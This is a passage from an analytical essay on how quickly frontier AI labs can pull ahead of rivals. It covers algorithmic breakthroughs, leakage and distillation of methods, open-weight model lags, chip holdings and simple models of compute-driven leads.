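Some of the jumps came from steady progress that reached a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't beat ships across the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the record-holding liners. AI research might have a similar threshold. If a model can't quite finish a project without help, a million copies may add little, but a small improvement in reliability could make those copies useful. In that case, a compute overhang could produce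 a jump without any single great idea, and people who watched the trend in reliability might predict it.

The transformer is the best candidate for a single idea with a very large effect on language models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it produced 72% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 training budgets. They describe progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. They estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the training budgets of 2017, the year it appeared. If efficiency doubles every eight months, a gain of that size equals about four years of progress. However, they compared a basic LSTM with a modern transformer that includes later improvements, so the jump at the time was smaller.

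Small improvements may matter less over the long run than their number suggests. Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that engineers constantly tune their software to a particular set of chips and size of model. They have to keep doing this because the chips and model sizes change, but the gains from tuning for any one combination are limited.

Reasoning models are a more recent test, and they began with something close to a compute overhang. The first ones used little compute for reasoning training compared with the largest training runs, so labs could increase it much faster than anyone could build chips. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* describes this compute growing about tenfold every few months, based on the step from OpenAI's o1 to its successor, o3. Epoch expected that pace to last perhaps a year, until reasoning training was as large as the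 biggest runs, and then to slow to about fourfold a year. On that forecast, labs would take many months to use up the overhang, even though the chips already existed.

The early gain was very large on some tests, though Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls its estimates highly uncertain. Over time, the result looked more like a faster trend than a single leap. Epoch AI found that after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. At 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, this is like compute growing almost 9-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Grace's history contains a similar pattern, in which 14 of 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply had a jump at the same time as at least one of those changes.

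It isn't clear that one idea caused the faster trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that several models without built-in reasoning are also on the faster trend. Reasoning probably contributed a lot, but something else seems to have started the acceleration.

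No recent jump has kept a model in front for long. OpenAI's GPT-4, an outlier when it appeared in 2023, led the index for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. These rankings don't show how long a lab kept a method or a model to itself before release, but they suggest that the public gains from a new idea have come in several steps, giving rivals time to respond. A method that made AI researchers ten times cheaper to run might give rivals less time, because the lab could use it without waiting for a larger training run.

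### Taking chips away from customers

A lab can also expand its research at short notice by moving chips from the service it sells. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running its models in 2024. If all of that went on serving customers, serving them took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute, and moving those chips to research would have increased research compute by 36%.

No good public figure exists for the reserve at today's labs. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* argues that past innovations generally didn't massively shift how compute was split between development and users, and predicts the same for reasoning models. Moving all of a lab's customer chips to research would double its research compute if customers now use half of its chips, and quadruple it if they use three-quarters.

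Doubling research compute in this way could be worth almost as much as making AI researchers ten times cheaper. If the lab doubles both its researchers and its experiments, its research effort doubles. With ten times as many researchers but scarce experiments, research effort rises 2.4-fold.

A lab that closed a major service to free chips for research would lose revenue that helps pay for its next chips, and its customers would go to rivals. It would have to expect a large gain from a short burst of research, or have investors or a government willing to replace the income. Rivals would also notice the closure and could move their own chips in response.

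A breakthrough that makes models cheaper to run avoids much of this cost. Suppose customers' requests take as many chips as the original 100,000 AI researchers did. After a tenfold saving, the research chips can run 1 million researchers. A tenth of the customer chips can handle the same requests, and the rest can run another 900,000 researchers, for a total of 1.9 million. Outsiders might see no change in the service. Cheaper AI would probably attract more customers, though, and the lab would have to choose between selling them the extra capacity and keeping it for research.

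## How quickly do new methods reach rival labs?

How much a lab gains from a new method depends heavily on how long the method stays secret. OpenAI kept its work on reasoning models to itself for about ten months, but one rival reportedly copied it within two weeks of the announcement.

### From o1 to public reasoning models

By November 2023, OpenAI had an early form of the work behind o1, its first reasoning model, under the name Q*. It released a preview of o1 in September 2024. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck's essay for Redwood Research, counts this as ten months of secrecy. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed that other companies already knew the method.

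Rivals moved quickly once they had seen o1. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models about two weeks after o1 was announced. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. R1 has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much compute as training o1. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, followed in February.

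Part of the explanation is what Epoch AI calls a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that others soon broke once one runner had. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, describes DeepSeek as extremely quick to change direction and says it released a reasoning model before many American companies did.

Whether R1 caught up depends on the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it 130 days behind the best closed models on a broad index, counting from the release of o1-preview. But on the tasks compared in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models hadn't matched o1 after 11 months. DeepSeek copied the central idea within four months, but open developers took much longer to match everything else that made o1 good.

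In 2020, Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than competing programs. Outsiders knew only the broad outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which used about half as much training compute. It scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

### Papers, people and coincidence

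A published method can spread fastest, because a rival can start testing it the day the paper appears. In 2026, the Chinese lab Moonshot published Attention Residuals, a technique that lets a layer of a network draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. A model with this technique needed 20% less training compute to match a standard one, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot's rivals could try the technique before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the large model that uses it.

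If a lab chooses to release a model's weights, rivals can also see its architecture that day, though developers usually keep their mix of training data secret. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, but models like it became much easier to obtain only when Meta released OPT-175B two years later.

A method can reach a rival sooner when researchers change jobs. Several of the researchers who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They may have had a comparable model about six months later, though that is an outsider's guess. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can protect specific information, but not the general skill that an employee takes to the next job. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that know-how spreads through hiring only if firms can identify the right people and use what they know.

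Theft is harder to date because a successful thief has reason to hide it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He thought a spy could learn them at a party in San Francisco or through an office window. That period has passed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the forecast came true.

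Methods are harder to guard than trained models. A model's weights are one very large file, which a lab can keep on a few secured servers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, that a method exists in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. A few lines of code or a short conversation may be enough to pass it on. The researchers list 44 ways an adversary could obtain a method, and the experts they consulted considered many of those that involve people highly feasible even for adversaries with few resources.

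Several labs sometimes make the same discovery independently, without any leak. Buck reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them in 2022. Labs that build similar models and run into similar problems will probably make more such discoveries in parallel, and each may believe that no other lab knows.

Most of these channels also let leading labs learn from trailing ones. Leading labs read trailing labs' papers, inspect their open models and hire their staff. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. A channel helps a follower catch up only to the extent that the follower gains more from it than the leader does.

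### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because the leader has little to gain from a weaker model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their own models on Claude's answers. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges, perhaps 100 billion tokens of text. That would be plenty, since DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to pass its R1 model's reasoning skills on to smaller models. Fast Company Middle East reports a smaller case in which someone allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to work out what made it so capable.

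Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The reduction can look much larger on a single test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into another family of models, the gain on a set of mathematics problems was equivalent to using more than 100 times as much compute, compared with only several times as much on difficult science questions.

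The copies also get worse as they get smaller. R1 answered 71.5% of the science questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for a copy with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% for one with 1.5 billion. Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can produce a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, because that usually requires large-scale training by trial and error. A follower still has to build the practice environments and run that training itself.

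The lag that distillation causes is hard to isolate. A follower normally can't start until customers can use the stronger model, and then has to collect the model's answers and train on them. Distillation also transfers abilities without necessarily revealing how the leader produced them, so a follower can match a leader's product while knowing much less about how to build the next one.

### How far behind are the open models?

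The best regular measurements of how quickly labs catch up compare open-weight models with closed ones. For each open model, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights were released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

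The lag is longer on cybersecurity tests. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of 4 to 7 months for two earlier open models, shorter than the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025.

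| Abilities compared | Date of estimate | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Understanding photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |

The general figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, deliberately or not, more easily than for questions they have never seen.

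These lags also reflect differences in hardware. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so those two labs would probably have trailed even if they had known all of its methods. Labs with large stocks of chips are much closer together. *The Epoch Brief* reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

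The general lag isn't trivial even when measured in training compute. Epoch AI found that the average lag of four months corresponded to 8 points on the index. At 4.5 points per doubling of training compute, that equals about a 3.4-fold difference in compute.

### Why products and methods can be different distances apart

Measuring the lag between public models misses any better model that the leader has not yet released. OpenAI, for example, finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.

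Buck thinks that competition has since made labs release models sooner. Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos Preview about a month after it began using the model internally, though it didn't make the model generally available then. In May 2026, Buck guessed that working inside a frontier lab was about as useful as seeing semi-public information, including rumours, 2.5 months early. The guess was about information useful for AI safety, and Buck considers algorithms the least important part of that. Still, it doesn't suggest that labs were keeping years of progress secret.

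Buck notes that if followers trained on answers from the leader's model, a practice called distillation, their scores understate how far behind their algorithms are. This matters for a software loop because a lab that can imitate today's model but doesn't know how to train a better one will fall behind again as soon as the leader stops selling access.

The gap between product releases can also overstate how long a method takes to reach a rival. If the rumour about Anthropic is correct, it could build a reasoning model about two weeks after seeing OpenAI's, but it didn't sell one until nearly five months later. A lab may know a method and still need experiments, safety tests and a long training run before it has a product.

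### Adding leaks to the race

A small extension of the two-lab model shows how much copying matters. Let g be the natural logarithm of the leader's algorithmic efficiency divided by the rival's. The leader's own research makes g grow by E a year more than the rival's research reduces it. Copying removes a share c of the remaining gap each year, so

dg/dt = E − c × g

When g is small, the leader pulls away. As g grows, there is more to copy, and eventually copying removes as much as the leader adds. The gap then settles at

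g = E / c

If the leader stopped gaining, copying alone would halve g in 0.69/c years, the copying half-life. With a half-life of six months, c is about 1.4 a year. An edge of 1 log unit a year means the leader's own research multiplies efficiency each year by a factor 2.7 times as large as the rival's. The gap then settles at a factor of e^0.72, or about 2. With an edge of 10 log units a year, it settles at a factor of e^7.2, or about 1,400.

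| Copying half-life | Edge of 1 a year | Edge of 3 a year | Edge of 10 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 3.0 times | 37 times |
| 6 months | 2.1 times | 8.7 times | 1,400 times |
| 12 months | 4.2 times | 76 times | 1.8 million times |

An edge of 10 is extreme but not absurd. In the simulated explosion with an 11-order-of-magnitude ceiling, the leader's efficiency rose about 60,000-fold in the first year. A rival that hadn't automated its research would have improved fourfold, giving the leader an edge of 9.6.

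The gap also takes time to open. With a half-life of six months and an edge of 10, it reaches 37-fold after six months and about 220-fold after a year. The leader would have to keep that edge for several years to get close to 1,400-fold, and would lose most of the edge as soon as the rival automated its own research or the leader's returns diminished. So the largest numbers in the table are limits that a real race would probably never reach.

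Even so, leaks that are fast enough today may be far too slow later. The copying half-life would have to fall to about two and a half weeks to limit the gap to twofold when the leader has an edge of 10. A rival can't copy that fast if it needs a three-month training run to benefit from a new method. The model leaves out this minimum delay, so it overstates the power of copying in a very fast race.

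Nobody has measured the copying half-life, and it can't be inferred from a steady lag alone. If the open models' gap of 3.4 times were entirely due to software, it would fit an edge of 1.7 a year (in natural log units) with a half-life of six months, or half that edge with a half-life of a year. Both cases produce the same gap now, but the gaps would diverge sharply if the leader's edge grew.

### What could keep methods in for longer?

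Companies have moved in both directions on openness. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, and that Meta, once a prominent advocate of open models, has backed away from them, though it plans to open some versions eventually. But after R1 came out, several Chinese labs began releasing weights, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed models. The recent open-weight lags don't show a general retreat into secrecy.

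Frontier labs are more consistently guarded about how they train their best models. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are one example. Buck expects labs to sell more finished applications, such as coding agents, which reveal less about the underlying model. Buck also thinks a lab would be under less pressure to release anything if its AI was speeding up its research and it felt safely ahead. Rivals began copying o1 after its release, and they can't infer a method from a model they have never heard of.

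Withholding a model has so far held rivals back for only a limited time. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was similarly good at attacking software without human help. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous of these abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Anthropic had released a version of Mythos to the public in June, so this case doesn't show how long a fully withheld model would have kept its lead.

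Labs could make distillation harder by watching for customers who collect answers on a large scale, or by selling their best models only to customers they trust. Either would cost them some revenue.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for methods, each aimed at a more capable adversary. The first two are mostly good practice that many frontier labs may already follow. The third adds formal classification of information and programmes against insider threats. The top two are meant to stop capable states and might require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. Compartmentalisation, which means letting fewer people know a complete method, is central to every level above the first.

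Secrecy rules that slow leaks to rivals also slow the lab's own researchers, because they learn from one another. In the leakage model, doubling the half-life from six months to a year raises the settled gap from about 2 times to 4.2 times when the leader's edge is 1 log unit a year. If the rules also halve that edge, the gap stays at about 2 times. A leader improving by 2.1 log units a year, against a rival's 1.1, would lose half its edge if its research slowed by only about a quarter.

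Automation may ease this trade-off. AI systems that do research don't discuss their work at social events or leave for other jobs, and a lab that relied on them could let very few people see how a new method works. But a thief could still copy all their notes and code at once, so the lab would have fewer leaks but potentially very large ones.

### Could AI speed up copying as well?

A follower also has AI systems that do research, and much of its work suits them. AI does best at tasks with a fixed goal, such as matching a result that a rival has announced. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, AI agents got good results by combining known methods but invented no new components. If the same is true in real labs, AI may help labs that are catching up more than labs that are trying to find new methods. Any lab with enough chips can also use open-weight models as researchers, and these are only a few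 months behind the best public models.

Software security gives a small example of how much AI can reconstruct from a hint. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code is public before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to build functioning attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each.

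Reconstructing a training method would be harder than building an attack from the Firefox patch. The patch shows where the flaw is, and an attacker can tell within seconds whether an attack works. When a lab boasts about a new model, rivals may learn only that something worked, and they then have to test their guesses with experiments that use compute. Chip export rules make those experiments harder for Chinese labs to run. The need for experiments will protect the leader less as AI gets better at predicting their results.

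Rivals are also trying to build the same self-improvement loop. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads AI model development at the Chinese company Xiaomi, said in March 2026 that there was already an "actionable path" to models that improve themselves. A statement at a conference is weak evidence of progress. But if several labs automate their research within a few months of one another, they may keep rediscovering the same methods, much as they did with the Chinchilla scaling laws.

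### Know-how that doesn't fit in a sentence

Some of a lab's advantage is know-how that rivals can't pick up in a conversation. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* concludes that a shortage of engineering expertise did more to delay copies of GPT-3 than the difficulty of discovering its algorithms. Training a very large model involves thousands of small decisions about how to keep the process stable, recover from failed chips and prepare the data. Many of these are unwritten habits, and an engineer may not realise they matter until they are missing.

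A thief could copy a lab's codebase in an afternoon, but much of it will be tuned to the original lab's chips and model sizes, and a rival with different hardware would have to rework it. The rival also wouldn't have the people who know why each part is there. AI should help, since it can read unfamiliar code quickly and adapt it. But it might also make the job harder if the leader's AI writes code much faster than a rival can absorb it.

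Copying other labs' methods still seems to take a lot of work. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Z.ai wouldn't need to spend so much on experiments if they could take finished methods from frontier labs.

If big ideas spread quickly and engineering skill spreads slowly, a lasting lead will consist mostly of engineering skill. Suppose that, without copying, a leader would pull ahead by 1 natural log unit a year, half from ideas and half from engineering. If copying has a half-life of two months for ideas and two years for engineering, the gap settles at about 4.8 times, and engineering accounts for 92% of it on a logarithmic scale. These half-lives are only illustrative, but they show why a rival could know every important idea at the leading lab and still be well behind. Distillation would let the rival narrow the gap without learning the engineering, for as long as the leader keeps selling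 access to its best models.

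## Who gains when compute is the limit?

A rival that knows all of the leading lab's methods still needs chips to use them. In the two-lab model, both labs have the same number of chips, but at the end of 2025 OpenAI probably had almost three times as many as SpaceXAI, the AI lab within SpaceX. If progress depends mainly on how many experiments a lab can run, having more chips gives a lab a lead that leaks can shrink but not eliminate.

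### How similar is the labs' hardware?

Frontier labs use several kinds of chip, so Epoch AI converts them into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by comparing how many operations each chip can perform per second. Its estimates for the end of 2025 include rented chips.

| Lab | Chips (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
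| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's total compute is fairly well established because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The estimate for Anthropic is less certain because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even larger gap unless Anthropic paid less per chip or added most of its capacity late in the year. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how many chips go to the AI lab and how many to other work, such as choosing which adverts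 people see.

Only some of these chips are free for research. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, which left roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents for research. Anthropic seems to keep a larger share for research. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 was for serving customers. If Anthropic had the same split at the end of 2025, it had about 800,000 H100 equivalents for research, and OpenAI's lead over it shrinks from 1.5 times in total compute to about 1.1 times in research compute. Epoch AI thinks DeepMind may have had around a million, though it infers this from a line in Alphabet's accounts that also covers legal costs and philanthropy.

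The three leading labs may have had similar amounts of research compute, but the estimates are too rough to show which had the most. Their compute probably remained similar in 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, while Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Some forecasters cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) expected each company to have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026.

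Epoch AI's count leaves out Chinese labs, and the public evidence about them is incomplete. OpenAI's research compute cost about $8 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the combined budgets that Denain and Wu found at MiniMax and Z.ai. Larger Chinese companies have more compute. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company, that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Even if each of those chips matched an H100, the cluster would provide less than a tenth of SpaceXAI's total compute.

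### What is twice the compute worth?

If research effort is proportional to compute, a lab with twice the chips does twice the research. Anthropic comes close to this assumption when it says that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a lab can run and how fast. The assumption is a simplification, because better researchers can partly make up for having fewer chips. In the growth equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to I^λ / A^β, where I is research effort.

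Now give one lab c times as much research effort as its rival. If their algorithms start out equally good, the larger lab's improve c^λ times as fast. As it pulls ahead, it has to work on harder ideas, so its growth slows towards the rival's. The gap stops widening when both labs improve at the same rate, which happens when

(larger lab's A / rival's A)^β = c^λ

Raising both sides to the power 1/β gives an algorithmic advantage of c^(λ/β), or c^r. The larger lab can also make its training runs c times as large, so its advantage in effective compute is

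c × c^r = c^(1+r)

If r is 1, a lab with twice its rival's chips ends up with twice the algorithmic efficiency and four times the effective compute.

| Chip advantage | Effective compute if r = 0.5 | If r = 1 | If r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times | 7.5 times |
| 3 times | 5.2 times | 9 times | 24 times |
| 10 times | 32 times | 100 times | 790 times |

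A fourfold advantage amounts to a lead of a little under seven months if training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold. The lead lasts as long as the larger lab keeps its share of the chips, but it doesn't grow beyond that. It also takes time to build up. If β is 0.5, a lab that suddenly gets twice as many chips as its rival will have algorithms about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's after one year and 1.6 times after two, so most of its early advantage comes from larger training runs.

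Leaks can remove only the algorithmic part of this lead. Even if the rival learned every method immediately, the larger lab could still train with c times the compute.

In practice, copying has made up for a lot of missing hardware. If r is 1, Anthropic's tenfold spending advantage over MiniMax and Z.ai should produce a hundredfold gap in effective compute. Yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of only about 3.4-fold. The comparison is imperfect because labs with more chips than MiniMax or Z.ai built some of those models. Still, the gap is smaller than even the tenfold difference in spending, and distillation can partly explain why.

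The limit on the lead also disappears if a strong software feedback loop is running. The formula assumes that better algorithms don't increase research effort. If AI does all the research, effort depends on chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and the algorithmic advantage settles at c^(r/(1−r)) instead. With twice the chips and an r of 0.8, the advantage is 16-fold. If r is 1 or more, the advantage never settles. The larger lab's extra chips then let it accelerate sooner, and its lead keeps growing until the lab nears the ceiling on software improvement.

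### How a better model buys more chips

Even without a software loop, the lead could grow if the larger lab's share of the chips increased. Cunningham and colleagues model the whole economy and include a loop in which AI raises output and some of the output pays for more compute. A single lab has a similar loop, even if AI does none of its research. A better model attracts customers and investors, and the lab uses their money to buy chips and build a still better model.

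This loop widens a lead only if revenue rises steeply enough as models improve. Suppose two labs spend the same share of their revenue on chips, and the ratio of their revenues equals the ratio of their effective compute raised to a power m. A lab with c times its rival's chips then earns c^(m(1+r)) times the revenue and buys new chips in the same ratio. Its chip advantage grows only if m × (1 + r) is more than 1.

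If r is 1, a lab with twice its rival's chips has four times the effective compute, and it has to earn more than twice its rival's revenue to increase its share of chips. If m is 0.6, the twofold chip advantage grows to 2.3-fold after one turn of the loop and 4.2-fold after four, when the lab has almost 18 times its rival's effective compute. If m is 0.4, the chip advantage shrinks to 1.3-fold after four turns.

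Nobody has measured m. It might be high for difficult programming work, where a customer may pay a lot for the only model that can do the job. It is probably low for simple tasks that several models do well, because customers can choose the cheapest.

Each turn of the loop also takes time. A lab can win customers within weeks of releasing a model, but it can't build a data centre that quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives an average construction time of about two years per building at one large Chinese site. If a full turn takes two years, the chip advantage in the example would take eight years to grow from 2-fold to 4.2-fold. A software loop with high returns could open a larger gap within months.

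### Anthropic's money and chips

Anthropic published detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times as high as a year earlier. But figures in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) suggest that it had begun to earn less from each dollar it spent on compute.

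| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute costs | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $2.07 | $1.71 |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to compute that it bought on short-term contracts, which Caijing puts at $5 billion for the quarter. Short-term compute costs significantly more than compute under a multi-year deal, so a lab that uses it to shorten the delay in the loop gets fewer chips for its money. Competition may be weakening the loop too, since price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. However, the table doesn't measure the value of research chips well, because they may not produce revenue until a later model comes out.

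Most of Anthropic's future chips come with very long contracts. The company has committed to spending $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. About half of the total falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

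Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If the company orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay. Amodei said the company therefore plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile. This caution limits how fast the loop can run, because a lab that fears bankruptcy won't order all the chips its most likely revenue would support.

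Investors can pay for a lab's chips before its customers do. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public, almost five times its third-quarter revenue, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and Google and Meta can pay for chips with advertising money whether or not their models are the best. A lead in AI helps a lab raise money, but several of its rivals can get enough to keep competing without one.

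The loop can also run backwards. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its compute bills remain. Under some agreements, Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. If a rival released a much better model, Anthropic could lose revenue quickly and still owe money for chips it ordered years before.

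Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. On that reading, revenue pays for recursive self-improvement rather than substituting for it.

### Could one lab escape by outspending the rest?

The leading labs are taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of all working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps quadrupling every year while the world's supply triples, their combined share will reach about 80% within five years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, also expected computing power to concentrate in the two or three largest labs, with shares of 15–20%.

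That would leave many smaller labs far behind, but it wouldn't put either OpenAI or Anthropic ahead of the other. So far, the loop seems to have helped Anthropic, the smaller of the two, catch up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.8 times as many chips as Anthropic at the end of 2024 and 1.5 times as many a year later. The ranges are wide, but a narrowing gap fits Anthropic's faster growth in revenue and funding.

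Labs have also taken the lead without the most chips. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but rents much of it out. Google DeepMind alone probably had about as many chips as OpenAI at the end of 2024, when OpenAI's models were ahead. Anthropic then took the lead in late 2025 with perhaps two-thirds as many chips as OpenAI. A modest hardware advantage evidently matters less than how well labs use their chips. We can't infer from these cases what a tenfold advantage would do, because no frontier lab has had one over its closest rivals.

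A lab that tried to outspend everyone would also depend on companies that might prefer it not to win. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. All except Meta are major cloud companies that rent chips to others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and could learn its plans from its orders.

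SpaceX is the clearest case of a rival supplying chips. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Renting can therefore speed up the concentration of compute, since a lab with weaker models may earn more by renting its chips to the leader than by using them itself. But the leader doesn't control those chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) explain in *Anthropic, Amended* that either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If Anthropic seemed about to outrun its rivals, SpaceX could take back its chips within months.

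Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on its competitors. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, other companies will find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity. It has agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. These deals would make it harder for a rival to cut off Anthropic's access to computing, though the company would still need chips from outside suppliers.

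Rivals could respond to a growing lead by pooling their hardware. On Epoch AI's estimates, the other four labs in the table had about 2.5 times as many chips as OpenAI at the end of 2025. If r is 1 and they could work as a single lab, they would eventually have more than six times OpenAI's effective compute. This would be difficult, because the companies would have to share secrets and agree on who controls the results. Chips in distant data centres are also harder to combine in one training run. Governments might push the labs to cooperate if they thought one company was about to become too powerful. More than half of the world's AI chips were outside the five labs, so a coalition could rent some of those.

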